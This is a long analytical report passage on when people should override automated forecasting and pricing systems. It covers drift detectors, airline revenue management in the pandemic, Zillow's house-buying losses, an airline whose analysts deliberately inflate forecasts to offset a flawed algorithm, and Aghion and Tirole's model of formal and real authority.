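Kremer and colleagues were testing an explanation that Massey and Wu (2005) called *system neglect*, in which people react mainly to the latest surprise and pay too little attention to how often such surprises reflect a real change. In three experiments reported in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu found that people underreacted most when conditions were unstable and signals were precise, and overreacted most when conditions were stable and signals were noisy.

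This fits the many small and often harmful forecast adjustments at the British manufacturers. It also suggests that an analyst who has spent years in a calm market will make too many changes before a shift and may make too few after it. But people in the experiment were only modestly slow to react. With a weight of 0.70, someone whose forecast is suddenly 100 units too low will be only about 30 too low after one period and 9 after two. Kremer and colleagues found that the mistakes reduced accuracy more in stable markets than in unstable ones. Their participants also saw true demand right after each forecast, whereas an airline analyst sees censored sales months later. Poor data may therefore delay people's response to change more than poor judgement does.

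### Automatic drift detection

Firms can also use software to detect drift. Most detectors track how often a model is wrong and raise an alarm when its errors clearly increase. One old method, CUSUM, adds up the amounts by which recent errors exceed their normal level and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. A lower threshold detects drift sooner but raises more false alarms.

These methods still perform unevenly. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) tested ten detectors on 16 datasets and found that they generally did worse on gradual changes than on abrupt ones. In a preliminary test on artificial data with gradual changes, the same detector missed 70% of the changes when attached to one prediction model, 40% with a second and 80% with a third. False alarms were about 238,000 observations apart on average with the first model, but only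 about 1,400 apart with the second. A firm therefore can't assume that a detector that worked well with one model will work with another. The models in these tests sorted cases into categories rather than forecasting demand, so the exact rates don't carry over to an airline.

Iovine and colleagues treat only worsening performance as a reason for an alarm. In the spiral, the forecast error shrinks every round, so a detector of this kind would raise no alarm after the first flight. Even an alarm on that first flight might not help, because the usual response is to retrain the model on recent data, and retraining on recent sales drives the spiral.

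Detectors that rely on errors also have to wait for outcomes. An airline that opens bookings 300 days ahead may not know for most of a year whether its first forecast was right. It can compare bookings so far with the usual pattern, but if customers have merely started to book later, demand will seem to have fallen. When outcomes come late, firms often monitor the model's inputs for changes instead. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that measures of these changes correlate only weakly with actual losses in performance. They can also raise alarms about harmless changes, as *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) finds with earlier methods.

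Because real changes are rare, false alarms can outnumber true ones. Suppose an airline monitors 2,000 routes and demand shifts on four of them in a given week. A detector that catches three of the four and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others will produce about 23 alarms, of which 20 are false. As with rare pricing errors, analysts may stop checking closely and dismiss the three real ones.

Making a detector less sensitive often means missing real changes. *What Changed* (2026) tried to adjust several standard detectors so that they raised no false alarms on unchanging data. Two had no setting that achieved this, and a third achieved it only at a setting where it missed every change in one group of test data. The paper's own detector made no errors on the paper's artificial data, but real data are less tidy. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*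 (2026) found that detectors raised false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs on two real data sets, largely because the data were already changing in ways unrelated to the change inserted for the test. Adjusting the thresholds to allow for this removed the false alarms but left the detectors with almost no ability to find the inserted change.

Newer methods are designed to ignore harmless changes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes one that limits the risk of a false alarm and raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence that a model's losses have risen too far above their original level. This suits a firm that cares more about money than about statistical differences. The firm still has to choose the right loss to measure, and forecast error would be the wrong choice for the flight with the spiral.

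It is also hard to know how well a detector will work on a change that nobody has seen before. In real data, researchers usually don't know when drift began, so they can't easily tell a late alarm from a false one. Cerqueira and colleagues therefore shuffle real data to remove existing trends, then insert changes at known points. They can then compare detectors fairly, but only on the kinds of change they thought to insert. Even from a prompt and correct alarm, a firm learns only that the old pattern has ended. If an airline has never sold tickets during a border closure, its records can't show how many people will book when the border reopens, and an analyst who overrides the forecast has to guess as well.

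## What happened when the pandemic and the 2021 housing market broke the forecasts?

In spring 2020 almost every airline had to forecast demand while borders were closed. *Using forecasting to evaluate the impact of COVID‐19 on passenger air transport*, a study made with Air France-KLM, cites industry figures showing passenger traffic 90% below the previous year's level in April and 70% below in August. Garrow, in *The First 100 Days*, points out that airlines had grounded planes after hurricanes and the attacks of September 2001, but had never had to cut capacity by 80–90% for months.

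Forecasts for the US housing market were wrong in the opposite direction, and by much less. In early 2021 house prices rose faster than software at the property company Zillow had predicted, so managers set the software to offer more. By November Zillow had bought thousands of houses for more than it expected to sell them for, and it closed its house-buying business.

### Why airlines' records lost their value

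An airline's system predicts how full a flight will be partly from a *booking curve*, the share of customers who have usually booked at each point before departure. Suppose 40% have usually booked 30 days ahead. If a flight has ten bookings at that point, the system predicts 25 passengers. But if nervous customers now wait until the last fortnight, and only 10% have booked 30 days ahead, 100 people will turn up. Nobody can tell from the ten bookings alone whether fewer people want to fly or customers are booking later.

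In 2020 airlines could no longer rely on their past booking data. According to INFORMS's *Airline response to COVID-19* (2021), Sander Stomph, a vice president at KLM, said that the old booking curves had become irrelevant and the data used to train machine-learning models were no longer valid. The same article puts the typical booking horizon at around ten days. *Innovations in Airline Revenue Management Since 2020* (Garrow, 2022) reports that lead times fell from 80 days at the start of the pandemic to 30 when traffic was lowest. The two sources probably measure different things, but on either account no single new curve could replace the old one. Nearly all tickets had also become refundable, so a booking was weaker evidence that somebody would fly.

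The flights also kept changing. A United Airlines manager quoted by INFORMS said the airline left a full schedule on sale until it could judge demand, then cancelled the flights it didn't need. Each cancellation could leave the same misleading records as one caused by a storm.

### Cutting fares on empty planes

Consultants at the Boston Consulting Group warned in 2020 that revenue management systems tend to lower prices when demand falls, which doesn't help if there is no demand to stimulate. Guerrini, McCaleb and colleagues give no figures for how often this happened, but the example flight with 150 seats shows how it could. Suppose full-fare demand drops from an average of 50 customers to 5. If it follows a Poisson distribution, Littlewood's rule protects 6 seats instead of 56, and the airline offers the other 144 at $100.

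In an ordinary slump, an airline that offers seats at $100 instead of $300 might sell some to holidaymakers. If the destination requires a two-week quarantine, perhaps no holidaymaker will fly at any price. The only customers might then be five people who have to travel and would have paid $300. They buy the $100 fare because it is available, so the airline earns $500 instead of $1,500. Cutting the fare to a third raises revenue only if it more than triples the number of passengers.

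The software is still working as designed, on the assumption that the seats it releases will find buyers who wouldn't otherwise have flown. Analysts can see from the news that this is no longer true, but they could also make the same mistake by hand. Guerrini and colleagues think that analysts often lean towards filling seats, and that this habit could have set off a race to the bottom. They recommended that companies write crisis pricing policies with criteria for overriding the system. For instance, an airline could set a minimum fare on each route and ignore any recommendation below it.

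### Forecasting by hand

INFORMS reports that many airlines at first went back to forecasting demand manually or began to use *shopping data*, records of what people search for when considering travel. They also looked for signs of demand that didn't yet show in their bookings. Southwest used the number of people passing through airport security, and Lufthansa used infection and vaccination figures. Alaska Airlines noticed that bookings followed searches about the virus and later about vaccine appointments, so it used these searches to predict bookings a week ahead.

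These examples come from *Airline OR Innovations Soar During COVID-19 Recovery* (Garrow, Lurkin and Marla, 2022), a summary of four industry conferences in 2021. Some speakers thought people would have to stay involved because the new sources sometimes contradicted each other. For example, if flight searches for Spain and infections there are both rising, someone has to decide which figure matters more.

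Airlines also had to decide how much past data to use. Leaving out the worst months, as Jander describes, doesn't provide an estimate of the recovery. Using only recent weeks lets the forecast react faster, but four weeks of autumn data don't show how demand changes at Christmas. Fiig and Wittman found that seasonal and day-of-week patterns had remained stable, while the volume and timing of bookings had not. At the conferences, they proposed keeping the stable patterns and replacing the rest. For example, if a holiday week used to bring 1.5 times as many passengers as an ordinary week, and current searches suggest that an ordinary week would now bring 400, the forecast for the holiday week is 600.

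Manual forecasting relied on experience just as many experienced people were leaving. Nearly 17,000 Delta employees, with an average of almost 25 years' service, took voluntary departure packages, according to Garrow's 2022 slides. That figure covers all kinds of jobs, so it doesn't show how many analysts Delta lost.

### Air Canada and United

Air Canada's director of revenue optimisation, Richard Cleaz-Savoyen, said in October 2020 that the airline had developed a process for deciding when to move from manual forecasts back to ones based on historical data. The process tested whether the data-based forecasts were consistent and stable. Air Canada was using it at the time for *no-shows*, passengers who book but don't turn up, and planned to do something similar for demand, one market at a time.

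Deciding by market makes sense because markets recovered at different speeds. A domestic route might have had regular traffic again while a route to Asia was still almost empty, so a single date for the whole network would have been too early for one or too late for the other. But a forecast can be stable without being good, as the flight with the spiral-down effect showed, and Air Canada's test could show only that a market had stopped changing.

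According to United Airlines' own slides, *UP from the Abyss* (2022), the airline's response early in the pandemic, when it had far more seats than customers, was to "turn off" the forecasts. The slides don't explain this further, but if a plane will leave half empty whatever happens, keeping a seat for a later customer is worth almost nothing, so the forecast normally used to decide how many seats to keep is of little use.

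The recovery was harder, because seats became scarce again on some flights and each new wave of infections affected demand differently from the last. United says it improvised a lot with sharply limited resources. Existing features of its system became much more important, apparently including *blended* forecasts, which combine several estimates. United also wished for more tools, and it later planned to develop *top-down* forecasting, which divides an estimate for a whole region among the flights. This takes far less work than correcting each flight separately. An analyst who expects 20,000 passengers to cross the Atlantic next week can enter that figure and let the software divide it in the old proportions.

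United kept the system and was moving it to cloud computing while analysts and support staff improvised. The airline describes the lessons of the pandemic as refinements to its earlier plans. Guerrini and colleagues had also advised airlines to recalibrate their systems instead of ignoring them. Consultants who sell such projects have an interest in giving this advice, but Schütze and colleagues had also ruled out fully manual control at a large airline.

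### Few measured results

Air Canada also built a second forecast, using a neural network, to advise its analysts. The software found where this forecast differed most from the ordinary one, explained the difference and recommended a change. For example, it might suggest that the ordinary forecast was too low for Monday flights two to three weeks away. Analysts could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. Garrow and colleagues report that this improved accuracy by more than 25% on average across 60 routes, but the test used data from before the pandemic. During the pandemic, Air Canada added invented data to represent different possible recoveries, but Garrow and colleagues give no comparable accuracy figure for that version.

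The software supplier Sabre reported a larger gain. In the 250 largest North American markets, its model's average percentage error was 17.7% with past bookings and fares alone, and 6.3% when shopping data was added. But Sabre sells forecasting software, and it isn't clear that the test covered pandemic months. The model also predicted the total number of travellers, whereas an optimiser needs to know how many will pay each fare on a particular flight.

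Newer suppliers said their systems could adapt faster than the established ones. Travel Weekly's *Pandemic prompts airline revenue management shake-up* quotes a consultant who knew of ten airlines looking for a different system, and the founder of the start-up Flyr, who said five of its seven airline clients had signed in the previous six months. The consultant thought airlines would never have a less disruptive time to change systems, which is plausible because pricing errors affect fewer people when few are flying. The new contracts show that airlines were dissatisfied or saw an opportunity, but not that the new systems forecast better.

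Analysts stepped in on a large scale, but it is not known whether their forecasts were good. None of these accounts compares an airline's revenue under manual forecasts with what it would have earned using the unadjusted system. At least 40 airlines had stopped flying by summer 2021, but this is not evidence of poor forecasting, because they lacked passengers and no forecast could have changed that.

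### Zillow's house-buying machine

Zillow was best known for its *Zestimate*, a free computer estimate of an American house's value. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, which made cash offers to homeowners, did light repairs and resold the houses. Zillow planned to earn most of its money from fees, and managers aimed to keep the profit or loss on each house within 2% of its price. At that margin, the business had to be very large to make money. The chief executive, Rich Barton, set a target of 5,000 houses a month.

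To make an offer, Zillow had to forecast what a house would sell for several months later. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in November 2021 that the median error of the Zestimate was 2% for houses already on the market but 6.9% for those that weren't. On a $400,000 house, those errors come to $8,000 and about $28,000. Zillow could survive such errors if it overpaid for some houses and underpaid for others by about the same amount.

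Zillow originally hired local estate agents to propose a price, compared it with the algorithm's, and had a second team in Seattle examine the result. Bloomberg Businessweek says that Zillow later minimised these steps to get offers out faster. In February 2021, Zillow made the Zestimate itself the first offer in some markets. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022) summarises investors' claims that this took the pricing expert out of the first offer. Zillow still inspected each house and deducted the cost of repairs before making a final offer.

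At that point, prices were rising faster than the algorithm predicted, so Zillow's offers were low and few owners accepted them. But the company made unexpectedly large profits on the houses it did buy.

| Quarter | Houses bought | Reported return on houses sold |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2020 | 1,789 | 6.7% |
| January–March 2021 | 1,856 | 5.5% |
| April–June 2021 | 3,805 | about 5.8% |
| July–September 2021 | 9,680 | $304 million write-down |

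Zillow wanted volume, and its first-quarter figures looked like a failure because it was missing its purchase target and falling behind a larger rival, Opendoor. In the spring, managers began a plan to catch up, called Project Ketchup. *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Parker and Putzier (2021), reported that the company built automatic increases to its offers into its system, one of which could raise an offer by as much as 7%. Analysts who were supposed to confirm prices found that the system routinely overrode their decisions. Some employees complained that Zillow was paying too much, but they were ignored or told that the model was working as intended. The investors' *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) quotes these passages and adds similar statements from former employees.

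The additions were also an override. Managers replaced both the algorithm's price and the analysts' price with a rule that covered every market. An analyst might have raised the offer on one house because its street was becoming fashionable, but the new rule raised offers whether or not anyone knew anything about the house. The analysts still had formal authority to confirm a price, but whoever set the additions now had real control over it.

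Purchases more than doubled in each of the next two quarters. In mid-October Zillow paused new offers and blamed a shortage of labour and supplies. On 2 November it announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Zillow (2021) reported a $304 million write-down on houses it had bought for more than it now expected to sell them for, and forecast another $240–265 million of losses in the next quarter. Bloomberg Businessweek puts the maximum combined loss, $569 million, at about $30,000 per house.

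### Was it the algorithm?

Barton said that house prices were far less predictable than Zillow had expected, and that growing further would make its earnings too volatile. The algorithm had misread the market that winter, but its offers were too low, which would lose Zillow purchases rather than money. Bloomberg Businessweek's sources, who included staff, competitors and business partners, blamed how Zillow used its software, not faulty code or bad data. The Real Deal (2021) quotes the finance chief, Allen Parker, telling analysts that Zillow had decided it "needed to increase our acquisition pace". His words support the view that the losses resulted from a business decision, though some of the other evidence comes from unnamed employees who may have preferred to blame their managers.

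The additions to Zillow's offers looked more reasonable in spring than in November. According to the court's summary of the investors' claims, they averaged 4–8%. Zillow had earned about 5.5% on the houses it sold in the first quarter. Paying 4% more for those houses would have left a profit of about 1.5%, and paying 8% more a loss of about 2.5%, both inside or close to the range it was aiming for. The higher offers would work only if prices kept rising as fast as they had over the winter.

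Zillow may also have corrected the same error twice. In June it launched a new version of the Zestimate that it said would react faster to market trends, but it kept adding to its offers until August. If the new version had already caught up with the market, Zillow was adding to prices that were already up to date. This can't be confirmed because Zillow has not published the algorithm's price and the addition for each house.

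Sellers may have made the losses worse through *adverse selection*, which happens when the people who accept an offer are mainly those for whom it is too generous. Suppose three houses are each worth $400,000, and Zillow offers $380,000, $400,000 and $420,000. The offers are right on average, but if owners sell only for more than their house is worth, Zillow buys only the third house and overpays by $20,000. If managers then add $21,000 to every offer, all three owners accept, and Zillow overpays by $63,000 in total, or an average of $21,000 per house.

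Zillow had evidence against adverse selection in early 2021. Its chief analytics officer said that when owners refused an offer and sold elsewhere, the sale price differed from the offer by less than 1%, whereas the two refused houses in the example would sell for about 2.5% more than Zillow had offered. But the officer's figure covered only houses that Zillow didn't buy, and it came before the additions. A later warning sign was the high share of owners who accepted. An employee in southern California told Business Insider that Zillow was buying 74% of the houses whose owners asked for an offer, when executives wanted 50–60% (summarised in Inman, 2021). That could mean that the service had become more popular or that the offers had become too high. No study has measured how much adverse selection cost Zillow.

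Slow repairs caused some of Zillow's losses. To make its offers more attractive, Zillow allegedly cut what it deducted for renovation and paid its contractors less, and some stopped taking its jobs. The median time Zillow held a house rose from about 50 days for houses sold in March to 84 for those sold in October. At the $225 a day an employee quoted to Business Insider, the extra 34 days cost $7,650 a house, about a quarter of the average write-down. The delay also left Zillow exposed to changes in house prices for longer, a risk the daily figure doesn't include.

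These explanations are mostly compatible. Thin margins made the business depend on volume, so managers raised offers and removed checks. The higher offers attracted more sellers than the contractors could handle. A more accurate algorithm would have reduced the pressure to intervene, but it wouldn't have protected Zillow from managers willing to add up to 7% to the algorithm's price. The investors' lawsuit may make more of the record public. In 2022 the court let most of it go ahead, treating the allegations as true at that stage without deciding whether they were. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports that the trial will begin in September 2027.

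### Why one shock was easier to act on

Airline analysts could see without a statistical test that 90% of their passengers had gone. Managers, analysts and suppliers all agreed that the forecasts were wrong, so nobody had to argue for overriding them. With so few bookings, people also had more time for each decision, and a bad one cost little. On the hypothetical flight with five passengers, the wrong fare lost $1,000, and the airline could change it the next morning.

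Zillow's average loss of $30,000 was about 7.5% of a $400,000 house, close to the 6.9% median error in its estimates. An analyst who thought one offer was too high could easily have been wrong about that house. The overpayment would have been clear across many houses, but only after Zillow had resold them. If individual errors are as large as the median suggests, and independent, about 33 resales are enough to detect an average overpayment of 5%. But a typical house waited 84 days for a buyer, and at the rate Zillow was buying, it would have bought nearly 9,000 more in that time. Until the resales came in, its reports showed the profits on houses it had bought earlier for less.

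The incentives differed as well. An airline could barely fill more seats in April 2020, so a volume target gave analysts little reason to leave the system alone. At Zillow, lowering the offers would have moved the business further from its target, and the losses that justified doing so had not yet appeared in the accounts.

Two cases can't establish that people override automated systems better when a shock is visible than when it is hidden. Airlines and companies that buy houses differ in too many other ways, and nobody has measured how well the airlines' manual forecasts performed. The Zillow case is also well known because it ended in failure. A company that raised its offers by 5% in a market that kept rising would have made money, and nobody would have investigated its pricing rules.

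Zillow's case suggests that better drift detection would not be enough. According to employees, people inside the company had already noticed that it was overpaying and had told their managers. The people who noticed lacked the power to lower an offer or stop the next purchase.

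## What happens when staff correct a faulty system for years instead of replacing it?

Like the managers at Zillow, analysts at a large US airline correct their software with an across-the-board increase, knowingly making their demand forecasts too high. The airline would probably earn less if they stopped and nothing else changed.

Hortaçsu and colleagues published their study of this airline in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2024. The airline, which stayed anonymous, gave them two years of ticket sales, fares, forecasts and website searches, covering about 300,000 flights on 470 domestic routes. It also gave them the code of its pricing algorithm. Researchers usually see only a firm's prices and have to guess how it set them. Most of the figures below come from the January 2023 working paper, and some may differ in the journal version.

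### Two departments and an old algorithm

The airline's pricing department chooses and files a menu of fares for each route, with conditions such as booking 21 days ahead. It monitors competitors but doesn't use demand models to choose the fares. The revenue management department forecasts demand for each flight. An algorithm then uses the menu, the forecast and the number of seats left to calculate how many seats to offer at each fare. Job advertisements show that all major airlines divide the work this way, as do many hotel, cruise and car-rental companies.

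The algorithm is a version of expected marginal seat revenue, a shortcut that extends Littlewood's rule to many fares. Its code has hardly changed in 25 years, according to the record of edits. The algorithm prices each flight as if no other flight existed. When one of two flights on the same day sells seats, the price of the other doesn't change, even though some customers would take either. The algorithm doesn't use competitors' prices. It also treats all future demand as if it arrived in a single period, which leaves out the airline's chance to change the price again later.

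These simplifications tend to make the algorithm undervalue a seat. If the airline refuses a cheap booking on the morning flight, the customer may buy a ticket for the afternoon instead, and the airline can reprice the unsold seat every day until departure. The algorithm leaves out both possibilities, which make refusing less costly.

The fault is most obvious when a flight has plenty of room, because the algorithm then offers the lowest fare the airline has set. Suppose 40 people are forecast to buy seats on a 150-seat flight if the fare is $100, and 36 if it is $120. Charging $120 would bring in $4,320 instead of $4,000. The algorithm offers the $100 fare anyway, because no later customer will need those seats. It compares the low fare with what a later customer might pay, but does not account for what the present customer would have paid.

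Demand is *inelastic* when raising the price by some percentage loses a smaller percentage of customers, so revenue goes up. Here a 20% rise loses 10% of customers. In the revenue management department's own models, demand at the lowest fare on the menu was inelastic in 98% of the sample.

The two departments also use separate IT systems, and the algorithm sometimes works from an outdated list of fares. In 11.7% of observations it allocated seats to fares that no longer existed, and the problem was persistent on about a third of routes. Customers couldn't buy these fares, because the airline checks that a fare is valid when somebody searches for it. Hortaçsu and colleagues did not measure what the mismatch cost.

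Even with the right menu of fares, one department can unintentionally undo the other's work. If the pricing department files a $50 fare to match a competitor, but the demand forecast is high enough, the algorithm gives that fare no seats and customers never see it. If the pricing department adds a fuel surcharge just as analysts raise their forecasts for a busy season, fares may rise more than either group wanted.

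### Forecasts that analysts know are too high

The revenue management analysts can't rewrite the algorithm or remove a fare from the menu, but they can change the forecast. As in the trade-fair example, a higher forecast makes the algorithm close the cheap fares sooner. At this airline, though, all the analysts inflate forecasts without expecting any extra passengers, mostly by multiplying the demand models for many routes by a single factor.

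On average the forecasts are 15% higher than actual bookings. The excess is nearly 25% about twelve weeks before departure and shrinks to 8% close to departure. This pattern makes sense if staff inflate the forecasts to correct the algorithm. The algorithm undervalues seats most when departure is far off, because the airline has many chances left to change the price. Near departure the airline has few chances left, and with fewer empty seats a small increase in the forecast is enough to move the price.

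Hortaçsu and colleagues call this a *kludge*, the economist Jeffrey Ely's term for a fix that makes up for a bad design without removing it. Accuracy is the wrong test for this kind of forecast adjustment, because an analyst who cut a forecast from 115 bookings to a correct 100 would improve the department's accuracy but might lower the airline's revenue. The forecasters at the British retailer did something similar when they entered the stock they wanted in the shops as their forecast. The airline's analysts, though, have a reason to limit how much they inflate forecasts, because their performance measures include forecast bias as well as revenue.

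Demand was inelastic on 38% of flights at the prices customers saw, but would have been inelastic on 98% at the lowest fares. Disabled World's *How Airline Ticket Pricing Really Works, Study Finds* (2023), a reposted university press release, credits the inflated forecasts with cutting the number of underpriced tickets by roughly 60%. This gives the analysts too much credit, because Hortaçsu and colleagues, in the October 2022 version of their paper, attribute the drop partly to strong demand on some flights, which closes the cheapest fares without any action by analysts.

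### Changing one thing at a time

To work out what the correction is worth, the researchers needed to know how customers would respond to other prices. They couldn't use the airline's own demand models, which treat each flight in isolation and use a single set of estimates for about 450 routes. So they estimated demand themselves, from bookings and searches on 39 routes where this airline was the only one flying nonstop. Their model separates leisure travellers, who tend to book early and care more about price, from business travellers. They then ran the airline's real algorithm on 10,000 simulated flights for each departure date and changed its inputs.

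| What changes | What stays the same | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing department removes every fare at which the forecasts show inelastic demand | Inflated forecasts, algorithm | −4.9% |
| Analysts lower their forecasts | Fares, algorithm | Falls |
| Analysts raise their forecasts by over 50% more | Fares, algorithm | Less than +1% |
| The researchers' demand model replaces the airline's forecasts | Fares, algorithm | Less than +2% |
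| One program sets all prices, using the researchers' demand model | Nothing | +14.3% |

The fourth result comes from the October 2022 version, and the last covers only routes with one or two flights a day.

The first result occurs because the pricing department, when removing fares that are too low, would be relying on forecasts that make early leisure travellers look less sensitive to price than they are. In the example, the forecast was that raising the fare from $100 to $120 would lose 4 customers out of 40. If it really loses 12, revenue falls from $4,000 to $3,360, so the $100 fare was the better choice. In the simulation, the airline sold 23.5% fewer tickets. Leisure travellers' *consumer surplus*, the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid, fell by 40%, while business travellers' fell by about 1%.

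This also casts some doubt on the 98% figure, because it comes from the same internal models. Some of the fares the department's models marked as too low were probably reasonable for customers booking months ahead.

Hortaçsu and colleagues conclude from the second and third results that the present forecasts are nearly the best possible, given the fares and the algorithm. The airline would earn less than 1% more under the best setting they found, which uses higher forecasts. Forecasts that high occur at the airline, but analysts usually revise them down quickly.

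However, "nearly the best" is an easy standard to meet here. Most flights have spare seats, so the algorithm keeps opening the same low fare under a wide range of forecasts. An analyst could choose a rather poor factor and still come within 1% of the best revenue. The finding is therefore stronger evidence for inflating forecasts than for the analysts' judgement of how much to inflate them. The researchers also tested changes in steps of 25 percentage points. Removing a 15% excess means multiplying the forecasts by about 0.87, which falls between two of those steps, so it is unclear exactly how much revenue this would cost.

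The new demand model adds less than 2%, again because the algorithm mostly opens the same fares. The model also completely replaces the inflated forecasts, so in this simulation the analysts stop inflating demand and the airline earns slightly more. Forecasts without the inflation seem to cost the airline money only if they are otherwise as crude as the present ones.

The full optimisation plans ahead, takes account of customers who switch between the airline's own flights, and uses the better demand estimates. Early fares fall because the airline no longer exaggerates early demand. More seats then sell early, so fewer remain and late fares rise. Leisure travellers' surplus rises by 8% and business travellers' falls by 23%. Total welfare, which adds the airline's revenue to both groups' surplus, falls by about 6%. What is a fault for the airline therefore lowers fares for business travellers,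 while the analysts' correction raises early fares for leisure travellers.

An example helps explain why single changes achieve so little. Suppose a seat on each of two flights is worth $150 to the airline, but the algorithm values one at $130 and the other at $90. The analysts use one factor for both flights, which adds $40 to each value and brings them to $170 and $130.

| | First flight | Second flight | Total error |
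|---|---|---|---|
| Present arrangement | $170 | $130 | $40 |
| Analysts stop inflating | $130 | $90 | $80 |
| Engineers repair the algorithm, analysts carry on | $190 | $190 | $80 |
| Both change | $150 | $150 | $0 |

If either group corrects only its own error, the result gets worse. This is the complementarity that Milgrom and Roberts described. The present arrangement also values both seats incorrectly, because the algorithm's error varies with how many seats are left on each flight and how many days remain before departure, and one factor applied to many routes can't match every flight's error.

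### Why the airline can't simply install the better version

A full optimisation has to find the best prices for every combination of seats left and days until departure. One flight with 150 seats has about 18,000 such combinations over 120 days. If customers can switch between two flights, the program has to price them together, which gives 2.7 million combinations. A third flight raises that to 413 million. Each further flight multiplies the number by 151, so faster computers alone don't help much. The researchers therefore limited their optimisation to routes with at most two flights a day. Even the existing algorithm, with all its shortcuts, took more than five hours to run each day in 2022.

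The simulated routes were also simpler than a real network. The researchers treated connecting passengers as a random loss of seats that prices couldn't influence, and left out cancellations, overbooking and competitors' reactions. The airline has to deal with all of these. It already runs another procedure on top of the algorithm to correct for connecting passengers, so the analysts' forecasts are not the only correction to the system.

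The third obstacle is outside the airline. Shared distribution systems restrict it to a fixed menu of fares. The airline could leave them and price more freely, but it would lose the travel agents who use them, and indirect channels sold about half of the tickets in the sample. The fixed menu also limits the benefit of calculating seat values more accurately. When the algorithm's estimate of a seat's value changed by more than $100, the fare changed only about 20% of the time.

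Lufthansa's continuous pricing faced these obstacles in 2022. According to documents that Hortaçsu and colleagues obtained, it still required the existing revenue management system. It adjusted filed fares slightly, and only for people who searched on Lufthansa's own website.

Olivia Natan, one of the researchers, said of the better prices that "in practice our solution could not be implemented", as Disabled World reports. But an imperfect algorithm could still improve on the airline's current one, which dates from the 1990s. The airline that Schütze and colleagues observed already corrects each fare for customers who would have paid more, which deals with one cause of the lowest-fare problem. None of the simulations tests a repair of that size with the departments left as they are, so it is unknown how much of the 14% a feasible change could recover.

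### A useful correction that protects the fault

This can be read as override working as it should. The analysts show no automation bias. They understand a weakness in their software and have found an easy way to offset it across hundreds of routes, and the airline earns more than it would if they entered the forecasts they believed. Hortaçsu and colleagues describe the arrangement as an equilibrium, in which each department does the best it can given what the others do. They found no sign that the departments had conflicting targets.

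The simulations support this less firmly than the word "equilibrium" suggests, because they test only a few changes for each department. The pricing department might do better if it used accurate demand estimates instead of the inflated forecasts to decide which fares to remove, or if it added fares between the existing ones. No computer could test every possible menu. Hortaçsu and colleagues have also changed their interpretation. In the abstract of an earlier draft, they said that the teams did not optimally account for each other's biases, but in later versions they call much the same decisions nearly optimal.

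The other reading is that the correction helps keep the fault in place. Managers see better fares than the algorithm would produce with uninflated forecasts, so they have less reason to ask for a new algorithm. They may also blame the forecasters when they see a 15% error in the forecasts. If the airline tested a better algorithm with its usual inflated forecasts, the new software would hold back too many seats, as in the third row of the last table, and the airline might reject it. The study doesn't show that any of this has happened. Computing limits and reservation standards might have kept the old algorithm in use even if nobody had inflated a forecast.

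The revenue management department knows about the fault, and the airline records both the original demand models and the analysts' changes to them. This makes the fault easier to deal with than the spiral-down effect, in which the error figures improve as revenue falls. But the airline now depends on the algorithm and the correction together. If a new head of department told the analysts to forecast honestly, cheap fares would stay open longer and revenue would fall, even though every forecast would be more accurate.

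Inflated forecasts also make it harder to notice a change in the market. Suppose a flight usually has 100 bookings and the analysts enter 115. If demand drops by 8%, the forecast is 25% too high. An analyst who knows the usual excess can work out what has happened, but at this airline 25% is normal early in the booking period. The flights date from around 2018 and 2019, so the figures can't show how well the analysts would adapt their factor in a crisis.

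The results may also not carry over to busier routes. The 39 routes in the simulations had about a third fewer passengers than the full sample, and no competitor flew them nonstop. On routes with a nonstop competitor, the analysts inflated their forecasts slightly more, yet inelastic prices were more common. An algorithm that ignores competitors could cost the airline more on those routes, or the low fares could be a sensible response to competition that the department's models don't capture.

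Those models cover only short-run demand. A fare that loses money this month might bring a customer back next year, and no department at the airline estimates that effect. Natan has suggested that airlines may forgo some short-run revenue to build loyalty or avoid attention from regulators. If so, some of the low fares on the menu are deliberate, and the analysts who inflate the forecasts are overriding their own company's decision.

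## When should a firm keep the right to override, and how can it make that right work?

The right to override is useful only if the person who holds it knows enough to use it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled this problem for a boss and a subordinate who must choose one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike at first, and some are so bad that neither person would choose blindly. Each can work to find out what the projects are worth, but may fail. If the boss finds out, she picks the project she likes best. If she doesn't, she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because she might pick something worse herself. The subordinate then has real authority over the choice, even though the boss keeps formal authority.

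In pricing, the manager is in the boss's position and the system is in the subordinate's. Suppose the best price for a product would earn $100, and the system's price earns $80 because its goal doesn't quite match the firm's. The manager finds the best price 30% of the time, and the system has a recommendation 90% of the time. If the manager can override, the firm earns an average of

0.3 × $100 + 0.7 × 0.9 × $80 = $80.40.

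The system's price takes effect in 63% of cases, although the manager could have refused it every time. If the system has the final say, the firm uses the manager's price only when the system has none, and it earns $75. The right to override is therefore worth $5.40, which equals

chance that the manager knows × chance that the system knows × difference in profit,

or 0.3 × 0.9 × $20. If the manager is so busy that she finds the best price only 5% of the time, the right is worth just 90 cents. Neither figure includes the cost of her time.

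Aghion and Tirole conclude that a boss should keep control of decisions she already knows a lot about, and hand over those that matter little to her or that she can trust the subordinate to make. For the car-parts retailer, this would mean letting merchants decide on new parts and leaving most old ones to the tool.

In this model an uninformed boss can safely approve everything, because an informed subordinate never proposes anything harmful. Aghion and Tirole note that the result depends on this assumption. If the market has changed, a pricing system may recommend a price that is worse than the current one, and a manager who approves every recommendation without reading it won't notice.

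The model also covers default execution, under the name *contingent delegation*. The subordinate acts without asking, and the boss can stop the project later at a cost. Suppose reversing a published price costs $30 in staff time and complaints. A manager who finds a $20 mistake will leave it alone, but she will reverse a $200 one. A firm can therefore let small price changes take effect automatically and require approval for large ones, provided that somebody examines the large ones. Managers at the family-run hotels copied large changes most readily.

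### When better software leaves people knowing less

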